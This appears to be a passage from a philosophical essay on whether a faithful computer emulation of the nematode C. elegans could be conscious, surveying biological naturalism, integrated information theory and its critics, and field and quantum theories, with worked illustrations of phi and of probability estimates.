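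Even people who agree with Seth about biology may reject the role he gives to prediction. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, describes the male funnel-web spider, which can spend years in a den ambushing passing prey. Staying there minimizes surprises, but no female will come to him, so to mate he must eventually leave and face the unexpected. Seth has replied to similar examples that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction does not serve to keep anything the same, since the spider's body is doing perfectly well in the den.

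Godfrey-Smith's other example is a coral that releases its eggs and sperm into the sea. It can do this at a good or a bad time, but it will never learn which, so choosing a better time does not make its later sensations more predictable. A worm laying eggs is probably in a similar position. Godfrey-Smith concludes that prediction serves action and not the other way round. If he is right, Seth's argument loses its main link between metabolism and experience, although another might replace it.

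Another gap in Seth's argument is that it leaves open what separates conscious from unconscious life. Plants, bacteria and the cells of the worm's gut all maintain themselves, and he does not claim that they are conscious. He suggests that the difference may involve combining many signals about the body and its surroundings to guide action. A computer can also combine signals, so Seth needs a reason why doing this produces experience only in something alive. His reason is that in living things the process cannot be separated from the material. His positive case for life therefore depends on his earlier case against separating software from hardware.

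The biochemist Nick Lane, whom Seth cites, suggests that bacteria already have a physical basis for feeling. Metabolism maintains a voltage across a bacterium's membrane, and Lane thinks this voltage gives the cell a summary of its condition. He gives a similar role in animals to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, and thinks anaesthetics work by disrupting them. If he is right, it is much more plausible that a worm feels something, but the bacteria it eats might too. The effect of the anaesthetic isoflurane on worms doesn't settle whether he is right, because mitochondria power neurons, and disrupting them would also disrupt ordinary signalling.

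### What a simulated metabolism keeps going

A simulation of all 959 cells would include a model of metabolism. One thing this would change is the voltage at which an ion channel's current reverses. Modellers usually enter it as a fixed number, but in a real cell it depends on how much of the ion is on each side of the membrane. For potassium it is

$$E_K=\frac{RT}{\mathcal F}\ln\frac{[K]_{\text{out}}}{[K]_{\text{in}}},$$

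where $R$ is the gas constant, $\mathcal F$ is Faraday's constant and the brackets mean concentration. With 5 units outside, 150 inside and a temperature of 20 degrees, $E_K$ is about −86 millivolts. Ions leak, so the cell has to keep pumping them back, which takes fuel. If the pumps stop, the concentrations gradually even out, $E_K$ moves towards zero and the neuron can no longer signal.

A modeller could add the pumps and a variable for the fuel. If the fuel ran out, the simulated pumps would stop and the simulated neurons would stop firing, as real ones do. But the computer would be unharmed, and somebody could type in a new value for the fuel and carry on. Unplugging the computer would stop the simulation however much simulated fuel was left, because nothing in the computer metabolises to keep itself going.

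*Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) grants that simulated metabolism differs physically from real metabolism, but argues that this difference alone does not show that consciousness needs biology, because the simulated process might still perform a similar function. Biological naturalists have to show that an organism's self-maintenance contributes directly to experience and does not merely keep the brain working.

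A hypothetical drug stops all the cells in someone's brain from making new parts for one second, while stored fuel keeps the neurons firing normally. If the person went on seeing as before, making new parts would be like repairing a bridge, which can carry traffic between repairs. A biological naturalist could reply that metabolism had not stopped, because the neurons were still using fuel. That is fair, but a computer also uses energy to send signals. Brain cells differ from a computer in that they rebuild themselves, and the drug had interrupted that rebuilding.

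Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, separates two versions of biological naturalism: that computers cannot match what a conscious animal does, perhaps because they have no metabolism, and that they could match it and still feel nothing. A faithful simulation of the worm would match the worm by definition, so only the second version counts against the simulation being conscious. Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, warns that many close links between life and consciousness do not bear much on whether AI could be conscious. The claim that matters most is that experience requires biological states. Seth's more modest claim, that we can understand our experiences only by remembering that we are living things, could be true even if a simulated worm had experiences.

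Schwitzgebel has two objections to the second version. The first is that intelligent aliens have probably evolved in many different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures made like us were conscious. This is a good objection to anyone who insists on carbon, but not to Seth, since the aliens would be alive. The second is that if two systems could learn, plan and behave alike while only one felt anything, experience would have no important psychological role. Seth could reply that something else in the machine fills the role of experience, just as a mechanical pump can fill the role of a heart. He would then have to explain why we should expect the substitute to involve no experience.

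### Roles and what fills them

The philosopher Ned Block doubts computational functionalism for a different reason, which does not depend on life as such. He explains it in a 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, and in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. Block distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, which is the mechanism that fills it. For example, electrical switches and mechanical gears can both fill the role of adding two numbers. Functionalists hold that only the role matters for consciousness, but Block thinks the realiser may matter too.

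He uses "realiser" to mean a mechanism, not a material. Neurons use potassium, calcium and chloride ions, but he would accept other ions, or perhaps even some arrangement of silicon, if they worked in a similar way. He compares consciousness with freezing, much as Searle compared it with rainstorms, because a computer can describe freezing without anything in it freezing.

Block suggests that the mechanism is the constant alternation between electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them. Comb jellies, which may be the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system during at least one stage of their lives. Block told Carroll that comb jellies never gave rise to more complex animals, whereas animals that combined both kinds of signal did. He calls the idea that this combination led to consciousness speculation, and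 notes that biologists still disagree about which animals came first.

The evidence is weak, because comb jellies are still thriving and one evolutionary branch is a very small sample. Godfrey-Smith also offers a simpler explanation for why combining electrical and chemical connections succeeded. Electrical connections are fast but may be hard to adjust through learning, which chemical synapses make easier. He accepts that switching between the two is a sensible way to build a nervous system, but cannot see why it should help explain conscious experience.

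SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* raises the related difficulty that the processes Block calls "subcomputational" might just be further computations on a smaller scale. If chemical synapses matter only because of their effects on other cells, a sufficiently detailed program could reproduce those effects, so the chemistry would not count against functionalism. Block needs the chemistry to matter in some other way, and he has not said how.

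The living worm meets Block's condition because its neurons use both kinds of signal. The simulation only represents both as numbers, and the computer's own signals are all electrical. Block thinks roles and realisers are equally likely to be the right basis for extrapolating from ourselves to other beings. Even so, the chance that a simulation of a conscious worm is conscious may be far below 50 per cent. The worm is more likely to be conscious if realisers matter, since its neurons work much as ours do, than if roles matter, since nobody has found a workspace or much self-monitoring in it. So if the worm is conscious, realisers are more likely than roles to be the right basis, and the simulation lacks those realisers.

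Suppose that the worm has a 5 per cent chance of being conscious if roles are what count and a 40 per cent chance if realisers are. These numbers are only for illustration. With equal odds on the two views, the chance that the worm is conscious is

$$w=0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.40=0.225.$$

The copy shares the experience only if roles are what count, so its chance of being conscious is $0.5\times0.05=0.025$. So $k$, the chance that the copy would be conscious if the worm is, equals $0.025/0.225$, or about 11 per cent. Most of the reasons for thinking this worm is conscious would not apply to its copy.

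### Electrical activity across the whole brain

Godfrey-Smith gives metabolism a smaller role than Seth does. He rules out consciousness in plants and bacteria, although they metabolise, and thinks that a conscious machine might not have to be alive. He thinks nervous systems are special because they combine the effects of cells on particular other cells, through synapses, with slower changes in voltage that form patterns across large parts of the brain. Doctors record such patterns in people as brain waves.

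His best evidence comes from experiments on fruit flies that the neuroscientist Bruno van Swinderen helped conduct. When a shape moved past a fly, the fly's brain showed waves of 20 to 30 cycles a second. The strength of these waves depended on whether the fly had learned to associate the shape with a reward, and they were much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state.

In a later experiment, researchers showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates, so they could tell from a fly's brain activity which one it was attending to. Flies usually prefer large objects. But after the researchers had used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain while it saw the small object, the fly attended to that object more often. The timing of its fast brain waves then became locked to the small object's flicker.

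Godfrey-Smith connects this with what experience is like. At any moment we see, hear, feel our bodies and are in some mood, all as parts of one whole. A pattern of activity spread across the brain would naturally be unified in this way, because every sense could disturb it. This is a more direct answer than Seth's or Block's to why a biological property should matter to experience and not just to survival. But it is only a resemblance, and waves that accompany attention might be a by-product of neurons working together. Block has also asked why the flicker of electric lights, which might disturb such waves, has no obvious effect on what we experience, and Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

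Godfrey-Smith says he does not know about nematodes. Even *Hydra*, a relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, has large-scale patterns of neural activity. Kato and colleagues found that many of the worm's neurons take part in a shared cycle, but they recorded calcium, which changes slowly, and the worm's synapses and gap junctions might account for the whole cycle. To find out whether the worm has the kind of activity he means, researchers would have to measure voltages across many of its neurons at once and test whether the cells also affect one another in more diffuse ways than through synapses and gap junctions.

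If they do, a modeller could include the effect in the simulation, but that would not satisfy Godfrey-Smith. He thinks a conscious system must actually have such patterns, and a computer can calculate them without having them. He therefore concludes that conscious AI would need new hardware.

### Biological computation

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru look for a position between Seth's and the functionalist's in a 2025 paper, which Milinkovic summarises in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They think brains compute, but not in the way digital computers do. They argue that biological computation combines sudden events with continuous change, operates at several scales at once, and is shaped by the need to save energy.

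Neurons show all three features. Milinkovic and Aru's *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* cites work from the 1990s which found that smoothly varying voltages can carry more information per second than spikes. A neuron that signals this way often combines spikes from many others into one voltage, so a single cell turns sudden events into continuous change. Some neurons also adjust their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels because this reduces the energy each spike uses, so the energy supply affects what the cell computes as well as how long it can keep working.

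The worm fits this description fairly well. Its small nervous system has both graded and spiking neurons, and the separate signals within its RIA neurons, which most models omit, help steer the whole animal.

But a detail missing from one model does not prove that a more detailed model would also fall short. If the scales cannot be separated, nobody will be able to build a faithful cell-by-cell copy. If somebody does build one, that will be evidence that the scales separate well enough in this animal, at least for its behaviour and neural activity. Milinkovic and Aru could still say that the copy lacks the right kind of computation, because it steps through a list of numbers while the worm's voltages change continuously in physical time. They would have to defend that claim separately, since the model would already include the energy-saving tricks and the mixing of scales.

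In *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), SelfAwarePatterns welcomes the term "biological computation" but asks whether new hardware is really necessary. Milinkovic and Aru think it may be, though they would accept a material other than living tissue if it computed in the same way. On their view, someone who wanted to build a conscious worm should look for the right kind of hardware rather than a better program.

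### Robots, chips and synthetic cells

Since none of these views rules out every artificial worm, it is worth asking which machines would come closer than an ordinary computer.

| Artificial worm | What it adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot body run by an ordinary computer | Real contact with its surroundings and a battery that it has to keep charged | Brain-like hardware and the ability to rebuild its parts |
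| Chip with analogue circuits for neurons | Real voltages that act on one another continuously | Chemical signals and the ability to rebuild its parts |
| Worm made of synthetic cells | Real metabolism, growth and repair | Possibly nothing |

A robot that sought out a charger when its battery ran low would really be regulating itself. Seth accepts that robots could do this, but points out that they would not be producing themselves, since somebody would have to replace a worn-out motor. The robot would seem a better candidate for consciousness to people who think that minds need bodies than to Block or Godfrey-Smith, who would want to know what its controller was like inside.

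An analogue chip used as the controller could represent a gap junction with an actual resistor, so that current really flowed between the two model neurons. This is much closer to what Milinkovic and Aru ask for, and it might satisfy Godfrey-Smith if patterns of voltage also spread across the chip. But many brain-inspired chips are digital, so we can't tell from that label alone whether a worm model is running on an analogue chip.

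Synthetic cells would meet nearly every demand. Biologists have so far modified existing cells and have not made one from scratch, but a worm built from cells that did everything a worm's cells do would simply be alive. A biological naturalist would have no reason to treat it differently from a worm that hatched from an egg. (Seth is more worried about accidentally creating consciousness in brain organoids, small brain-like structures that scientists grow from human cells, than in chatbots.)

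Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that new machines are a problem for biological naturalism. Engineers already build AI systems that use predictive processing, chips that run in continuous time and robots with bodies, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industry in mind. Most of the properties on Seth's list are therefore unique to living things only for now. If biological naturalists define life by such properties, they may soon have to count some machines as alive. If they instead keep choosing properties that machines still lack, they will have to change their theory each time a new product acquires one.

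Seth can accept the first option more easily than Kleiner suggests, since he already says that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense. But the concept of life would then explain little in his theory. He would have to say which property matters and why, and a machine with that property would meet his requirement whether or not anybody called it alive.

Kleiner defines biological naturalism without having to define life. He generalises Putnam's definition of functionalism to any mathematical description, so that functionalism in this wide sense is true if some kind of formal description picks out everything that can feel pain, along with the inputs that cause it. Biological naturalism is then the claim that no such description exists. This creates a serious problem for Seth, who hopes to explain experience with the mathematics of free energy. If he succeeded, he would have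 found such a description, and biological naturalism in Kleiner's sense would be false.

The biologist Michael Levin raises a different objection. His group has made "xenobots", clusters of frog cells that organise themselves and move about in ways nobody would have expected from those cells. Seth treats them as evidence of how much living matter can do. Levin draws nearly the opposite lesson. His commentary on Seth, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to surprising abilities in very simple systems and to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and concludes that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what consciousness can be made from. *There’s Plenty of Room Right Here* adds that asking when a cyborg stops being an organism and becomes a machine forces us to draw an arbitrary line.

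A difference can be real even if the boundary is gradual, as with day and night. But hybrids show where biological naturalists have to be more precise. Suppose a surgeon replaced all 302 of a worm's neurons with chips and left its other 657 cells alone. The worm would still eat, repair its gut and lay eggs, so it would be a living system by any ordinary standard. Block and Godfrey-Smith can say that it probably feels nothing, because their arguments concern how nervous systems work. Someone who thinks life itself is what matters would have to say which of the worm's cells need to be alive, and why.

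## Theories on which the physical structure of the machine decides

A supporter of integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, would want to know how the 302 chips in that half-artificial worm were built and how they acted on one another, not whether any of its cells were alive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* cites IIT as an example of the view that consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. On this view, a silicon brain could be conscious, but a perfect simulation of a living brain might not be.

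### From experience to its physical basis

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain or from behaviour. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) set out its current main version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They take as certain that experience exists, and list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. They turn each property into a requirement that a set of physical units, such as neurons or logic gates, must meet to have an experience.

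| Every experience is | So the units must |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic: it exists for itself | Affect one another, and not just the outside world |
| Specific: it is this one | Pick out one particular earlier state and one later state |
| Unified: it does not split into separate experiences | Do this as a whole, in a way that separate groups could not |
| Definite: it contains this much and no more | Form a set with a definite border |
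| Structured: it has parts and relations | Include smaller groups whose causes and effects overlap |

In *Integrated information theory* (2026), a sympathetic critique, Barrett, Milinkovic, Anil Seth and colleagues think that only the fourth property is not obvious from introspection. The step from the left column to the right is easier to doubt. Albantakis and colleagues present it as an inference to a good explanation, not a proof. Someone could agree that experience is always unified and still doubt that its physical basis must be unified in the same sense, just as the physical basis of seeing red need not be red.

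### Two units that drive each other

A simplified measure shows what "unified" means here. Two units, A and B, are each either on (1) or off (0), and each copies the other at every tick of a clock. Kanai and Ma's two-part circuit does this when nothing outside it interferes. If A is on and B is off, the next state will certainly be 01, with A off and B on.

Now cut the connection from B to A and let a coin toss decide A's next state. The probability of 01 falls from 1 to ½. We can measure the loss as

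$$\log_2\frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}}=\log_2\frac{1}{1/2}=1\ \text{bit},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the next state with the connection intact and $p_{\text{cut}}$ is its probability without it. Cutting the connection from A to B also costs 1 bit. The simplified measure is the smaller of the two losses.

| Wiring | State after 10 | Loss from cutting B to A | Loss from cutting A to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
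| Each copies the other | 01 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each copies itself | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copies itself and B copies A | 11 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

The units in the second row are just as predictable as those in the first, but they are two separate systems. In the third row, which matters more for computers, A affects B but B never affects A, so the pair does not count as one system. Neither does any larger network in which signals run only forwards.

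IIT's own version of this measure is $\varphi_s$ ("small phi"). It is calculated both for where the present state came from and for where it leads, and the lower result is used. Each loss is also weighted by a probability, so the unit is the "ibit", or intrinsic bit. A system with more than two units can be divided in many ways, and the division used is the one with the smallest loss after allowing for how many connections each division cuts. For the pair that copy each other, the one-way and two-way cuts tie on this test. In a tie, the larger loss is used, so $\varphi_s$ is 2 ibits.

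But according to IIT, a set of units with positive $\varphi_s$ is conscious only if its $\varphi_s is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. Albantakis and colleagues call such a set a complex. The comparison also covers levels of detail, so one would have to try molecules, neurons and groups of neurons as the units, over milliseconds and over seconds.

The last step is to calculate the full Φ ("big phi") for the winning complex. This means working out what every smaller group of units within it causes and is caused by, finding where these causes and effects overlap, and adding up the results. In the theory, $\varphi_s$ determines what is conscious, Φ measures how much consciousness it has, and the pattern of overlaps is supposed to determine what the experience is like.

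The formula is still changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) adds the requirement that a system have a range of alternative states available, which makes the result depend on how deterministic the system is. If a system needs some randomness to meet this requirement, a pair that copies perfectly might no longer qualify.

### Four units and the computer that copies them

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a simulation of a network of four on-off units, P, Q, R and S. They designed a small computer of 117 units to run the simulation. It has the usual parts: registers for the program and for the simulated state of each of the four units, a clock, and a multiplexer, which selects the next state according to the program. The computer takes eight updates to work out each step of the network,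 and it reproduces the network's sequence of states indefinitely.

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the four units of the target form a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a $\varphi_s$ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6 ibits. Treating groups of gates as larger units did not unify the computer into a single complex, partly because signals between its parts must pass through a few bottlenecks.

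They then replaced the target with four units that follow a different rule, known as Rule 110. The target's causal structure changed a great deal, but the computer's stayed simple and much the same, because a program is a pattern of on and off states in some of the computer's registers. Loading a new program changes that pattern but leaves the wiring as it was.

The computer probably meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing the target's computation, since each target unit has its own register, and changing a register would change the later states correctly. The two sides can therefore agree about which computation the machine carries out but disagree about whether it has the experience. Chandaria and colleagues note that the target and the computer have different algorithmic structures, and some functionalists could deny the computer experience on that basis. They could still grant experience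 to a worm emulation, because it calculates each neuron's voltage from those of its neighbours, whereas the computer looks up the next state in a stored table. Supporters of IIT cannot draw this distinction, because both programs would run on the same kind of hardware.

Findlay and colleagues worked out what the theory implies, which is not evidence that it is true. They analysed a much simpler machine than a modern processor. They argue that one could extend it to simulate anything without making it more integrated, but conclude more cautiously that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in our brains without having our experience.

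Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch defend this conclusion in *Consciousness* by comparing the simulation to a simulation of a giant star. The star bends space-time because it has mass, but a computer simulating it does not. This resembles Searle's rainstorm, with the advantage that it identifies what the simulation lacks. If experience consists of physical parts acting on one another as a whole, a list of numbers describing those parts doesn't have it.

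### The worm, its copy and a worm-like chip

The living worm is a good candidate for consciousness on this theory. Many of its neurons affect one another in both directions, through gap junctions and through synapses that run back towards the senses, so at least some large group of them probably has a positive $\varphi_s$. The theory does not require the worm to have a workspace or a capacity for reflection.

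IIT attributes at least a trace of experience to almost everything, so attributing some to the worm is not a strong claim. Barrett and colleagues explain that, on this theory, all matter belongs to one complex or another, though most complexes are tiny and have almost no content. The more important question is therefore whether the worm has one fairly large complex or thousands of tiny ones. Its 20 pharyngeal neurons form their own nervous system, so they might be a separate complex from the neurons in its head, in which case one worm would have at least two experiences. The best units might also be smaller than neurons, since parts of the RIA neuron carry different signals.

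Even if IIT were correct and the worm had a high Φ, we would not know whether the worm could suffer, for example whether fructose feels bad to it. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how the theory could account for the capacity for suffering.

Under IIT, an exact emulation on an ordinary computer has almost no experience, and none of the worm's. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the computer would probably divide into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) adds that small groups of transistors may have a trivially low but nonzero Φ, so the machine might contain scattered, minute experiences. In the earlier formula, a supporter of IIT should set $w$ high and $k$ close to zero, so the chance $P$ that the copy inherits an experience is also close to zero.

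*The Problem with Phi* reports that Tononi and Koch expect a neuromorphic device (one with brain-inspired circuits) to be conscious if its connections and dynamics are similar enough to the brain's. On this view, a chip wired like the worm's nervous system could behave identically to a simulation on an ordinary computer, but only the chip would have anything like the worm's experience.

The chip's physical connections would have to match the worm's. If simulated neurons take turns using the same circuit, or all their messages go through one shared channel, the chip may have the same bottlenecks as a computer. The Si elegans project came closer with its plan for 302 separate chips signalling to one another by light. But Albantakis and colleagues also require each unit to be more integrated as a whole than any of its parts. If an electronic neuron is a small computer that fails this requirement,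 it does not count as a unit, and a network of 302 of them might not form a complex like the worm's. An analogue circuit in which real currents stand in for the neuron's currents has a better chance of counting as a unit.

Nobody has done the calculation. In 2025, Marshall and colleagues proposed analysing a model of a neuromorphic computer while it simulated a simple target. They thought the computer might have little causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or one that matched the target's. Only a match would suggest that a worm simulated on a neuromorphic computer could have a worm's experience.

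### Why nobody knows the worm's Φ

One published study comes close to estimating the worm's Φ. *Dynamical Complexity in the C.elegans Neural Network* (2015) calculated $\Phi_{AR}$, a substitute for Φ designed for recordings that change over time. The calculation divided the network into large groups rather than single neurons. It therefore bears on the worm's consciousness only if results for large groups correlate with results for small ones, an assumption the paper describes as unproven even for the human brain.

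The full calculation is infeasible because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With 302 neurons, there are about $8\times10^{90}$ sets that might be the complex. The set of all 302 can be split in two in about $4\times10^{90}$ ways. A computer that checked a billion billion splits a second would need about $10^{65}$ years to check them all, and this covers only splits into two parts, at one level of detail, for one state of the worm.

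Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems such as brains, so a faster way to calculate it would not be enough. The formula uses the probability of each next state given only the present state, but at many levels of description that probability also depends on past states. For example, the worm's present voltages do not fully determine how it will react to fructose, because its reaction also depends on tyramine left over from an earlier encounter. One could add tyramine to the description, but IIT requires comparing all levels of description, including those that leave it out.

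The formula also treats every possible state as equally likely beforehand, which works for units that are on or off but not for a voltage that can take any value on a scale with no fixed ends. Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, and that the existing substitutes for it are not even approximations. An approximation has a known maximum error, as when an engineer uses Newton's laws instead of Einstein's to plot a rocket's course. The substitutes for Φ have no known maximum error and are more like using a country's economic output to judge its standard of living.

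The favourable conclusion about the worm rests on its wiring having many loops, and nobody has a number to support this. The conclusion about the computer is a little firmer, because a network in which signals cannot return from one part to another has a $\varphi_s$ of zero, whatever its size.

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the best-known objection to IIT in 2019. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that a strictly feed-forward system, with a Φ of zero, can perfectly reproduce the inputs and outputs of any system that has feedback and a positive Φ. One "unfolds" the feedback, as in Kanai and Ma's circuit. Unfolding one second of the worm's life would take about three million copies of neurons.

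Tononi's group had themselves described such a pair in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out an earlier version of the theory. They compared a highly integrated network with a feed-forward one that gives the same outputs over at least four time steps. Under that version, the first would be conscious and the second would be a "zombie".

Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection about evidence. Scientists find out whether people are conscious from what they say and do. A person's unfolded twin would use the same words to say it was conscious. If we believe the twin, IIT is false. If we don't, reports aren't evidence of consciousness, and we have lost the evidence that was supposed to support IIT.

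Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argue in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) that the problem is much wider. If a theory predicts experience from what goes on inside a system, its prediction changes when the system is replaced with one that has different insides but gives the same reports. On common assumptions about how experiments work, most current theories would already be false. A theory can avoid this by tying experience strictly to behaviour, but then no report could contradict it, so nobody could test it.

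Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) returns to this dilemma and argues that consciousness requires continual learning. If that is right, no worm simulation with fixed connections is conscious. A faithful simulation could still be conscious, since it would have to learn as the worm does.

Supporters of IIT reply more directly that the theory can be tested on people, since nobody has ever found a person with an unfolded brain, and then extended to other cases. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory is untestable, and functionalists say much the same when they extend their principle from people to worms. But experiments on healthy people can't easily show which of the two views is right, because a human brain has whatever computation or physical structure consciousness requires. The emulated worm would carry out the right computation without having the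 right physical structure, and no experiment on people reproduces that situation exactly.

### Simple circuits with enormous Φ

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He looked for systems that nobody would call conscious but have a very high Φ. One was a circuit for decoding Reed-Solomon codes, which correct errors on compact discs. According to integrated information theory, a large enough circuit of this kind would be far more conscious than a person.

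An even simpler case is a square grid of XOR gates, each connected to its neighbours, where every gate is off and nothing happens. In *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, Pruss (2024) notes that the grid's integrated information, in Aaronson's simplified version, can grow with the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with 100 times as many gates can have 10 times as much.

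Tononi accepted the conclusion. In a 14-page reply, which Aaronson introduces in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi advised him to stare at a blank wall and reconsider. Tononi's group thinks our experience of empty space comes from grids of neurons, so an idle grid might experience something similar.

Barrett and colleagues try to make this easier to accept. They argue that a high Φ at one moment is not the same as a rich mental life. The idle grid would have a single, unchanging experience of empty space and nothing else, not even a sense of time. They admit that some people will still find this a problem.

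Aaronson's objection has since become harder to answer. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that certain rings of simple units count as complexes under the 4.0 rules and have an enormous Φ. Each unit comes on if an odd number of units were on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. The proof covers rings of eight or more units whose number is not a multiple of three, and a computer has checked every step. With 20 units Φ is more than 26 million, and with 40 it is more than $10^{46}$.

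These rings also avoid part of Barrett and colleagues' reply, because they need not be idle. If one unit is on at the start, three are on at the next step. No two states lead to the same next state, so once the ring starts changing, it never stops.

A supporter of IIT has two answers left. The first is that a real ring would consist of transistors, so its gates might not qualify as units. The second is that the rings are perfectly deterministic, so the 2025 revision might give them a much lower score. Neither is very satisfying, because the first leaves open what happens if somebody finds a component that does qualify, and critics may see the second as changing the formula to avoid an awkward result. If forty trivial units can have that much consciousness, it doesn't mean much that the worm's nervous system has some.

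### Tests on people

The best evidence for IIT comes from a test in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. The response spreads widely and varies from place to place when people are awake, but stays local and looks much the same everywhere when they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Doctors use a score based on this test, the perturbational complexity index, to look for signs of consciousness in patients who cannot respond.

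IIT inspired the test, and Marshall and colleagues count its success as evidence for the theory. They also point to the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but seems unnecessary for experience. Its circuits are mostly separate modules in which signals run forwards, as we would expect from IIT. Barrett and colleagues agree that these results are encouraging but point out that global workspace theory arguably fits the magnetic test equally well. So does a weaker form of IIT, on which integration accompanies consciousness in brains but is not identical to consciousness in every system. Only the strong form implies that the worm emulation has little or no experience.

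In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test designed jointly by supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory. The results contradicted predictions of both theories. For IIT, the main problem was that areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised while people kept seeing an image. The same year, a group of critics published a paper arguing that IIT is unscientific, and Tononi and his colleagues replied. The test results suggest that at least some of IIT's predictions can fail, although synchrony is an indirect consequence of the theory and nobody measured Φ.

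IIT makes the more distinctive prediction that a neuron that could fire but doesn't still contributes to experience, while one that has lost the ability to fire does not. This makes sense of the idle grid. It also commits IIT's supporters to the claim, which Maudlin found so hard to believe, that cutting an unused synapse can change what someone feels. If they are right, Gidon and colleagues' device that injects no current might change an experience too. IIT therefore faces the same kind of puzzles about idle parts as computational functionalism.

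Aaronson (2019) argues in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that none of these theories can be checked against an independent measure of consciousness. The magnetic test comes closest to such a measure in people, but doctors had to calibrate it on people who could say whether they had been conscious.

### Fields and quantum processes

Some theorists attribute consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden has defended such a theory, and Barrett has suggested rewriting IIT in terms of fields. Physicists describe the world at its most basic level with continuous fields, and Barrett and colleagues note that the electromagnetic field is unusual in that it can take on complicated shapes. On their proposal, neurons still matter because they give the field its shape.

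Kanai and Ma accept that a digital simulation may lack experience if experience depends on such a field. A program could calculate the worm's field at every point without producing it. The computer would have its own field, but the layout of its circuits would give that field a very different shape from the worm's. Even a chip with the worm's exact wiring might not reproduce the worm's field, because a field depends on where the parts are and what lies between them, not only on which parts connect. The neuromorphic worm could therefore be conscious according to the present version of IIT but not according to a field theory.

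If the field affects when neurons fire, a faithful emulation has to include that effect, and the disagreement is about whether calculating the field is enough for consciousness. If the field doesn't affect the neurons, the worm would behave exactly the same without any experience, and it becomes hard to explain how people can talk about their own experiences.

In the best-known quantum theory, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that moments of experience occur when quantum states collapse inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes found in neurons and other cells. Many physicists doubt that such delicate states could last long enough in warm, wet tissue. The worm's neurons also contain microtubules, so the theory might allow the worm some experience.

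Penrose also thinks that no program can compute the process behind conscious thought. If that process affected a worm's behaviour, nobody could make a fully faithful copy on an ordinary computer, however good the data. A program that matched living worms in every test would be evidence that the process does not affect behaviour, at least in worms. If the process did not affect behaviour, the copy could pass every test and still feel nothing.

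On Penrose and Hameroff's theory, a quantum computer running the simulation would not automatically be conscious, since it would need the particular kind of collapse they describe. Marshall and colleagues suggest that entanglement, which links the states of separate particles, might add to a system's integration, so a quantum computer could have a higher Φ than an ordinary one running the same simulation.

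## What could count as evidence, and how an emulated animal should be treated

A faithful copy of the worm must, by definition, retreat from fructose, learn smells and go still under a simulated anaesthetic. Its modelled neural activity must also match the worm's. Functionalists, biological naturalists and supporters of integrated information theory therefore predict the same results from every test of its behaviour or modelled neural activity. The copy is equally likely to pass such a test whether or not it feels anything, so by Bayes' rule, passing should not change anyone's estimate of the odds that it does.

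### What tests of a copy can show

The same problem affects an emulated human brain. It would respond to a simulated magnetic pulse just as the original would to a real one, so it would get the same score on the test that doctors use for unresponsive patients. Researchers could measure the computer's own circuits instead, but nobody knows what a score calibrated on people would mean for a chip. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper says that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to give us reason to trust a measurement, and that a theory which made correct predictions about human brains might still be wrong about machines.

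The philosopher Anders Sandberg is more hopeful. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests building a human emulation and asking whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain. He thinks this would start to give us philosophically relevant information. But if the original person would have said yes, a faithful emulation will also say yes, whether or not it feels anything. A surprising answer would be more useful. If a cell-by-cell emulation sincerely reported that its colours had vanished, its builders would learn that they had left out something that affects what people say about their experience. They would presumably add it and try again, but once the emulation said yes, they still wouldn't know whether it felt anything.

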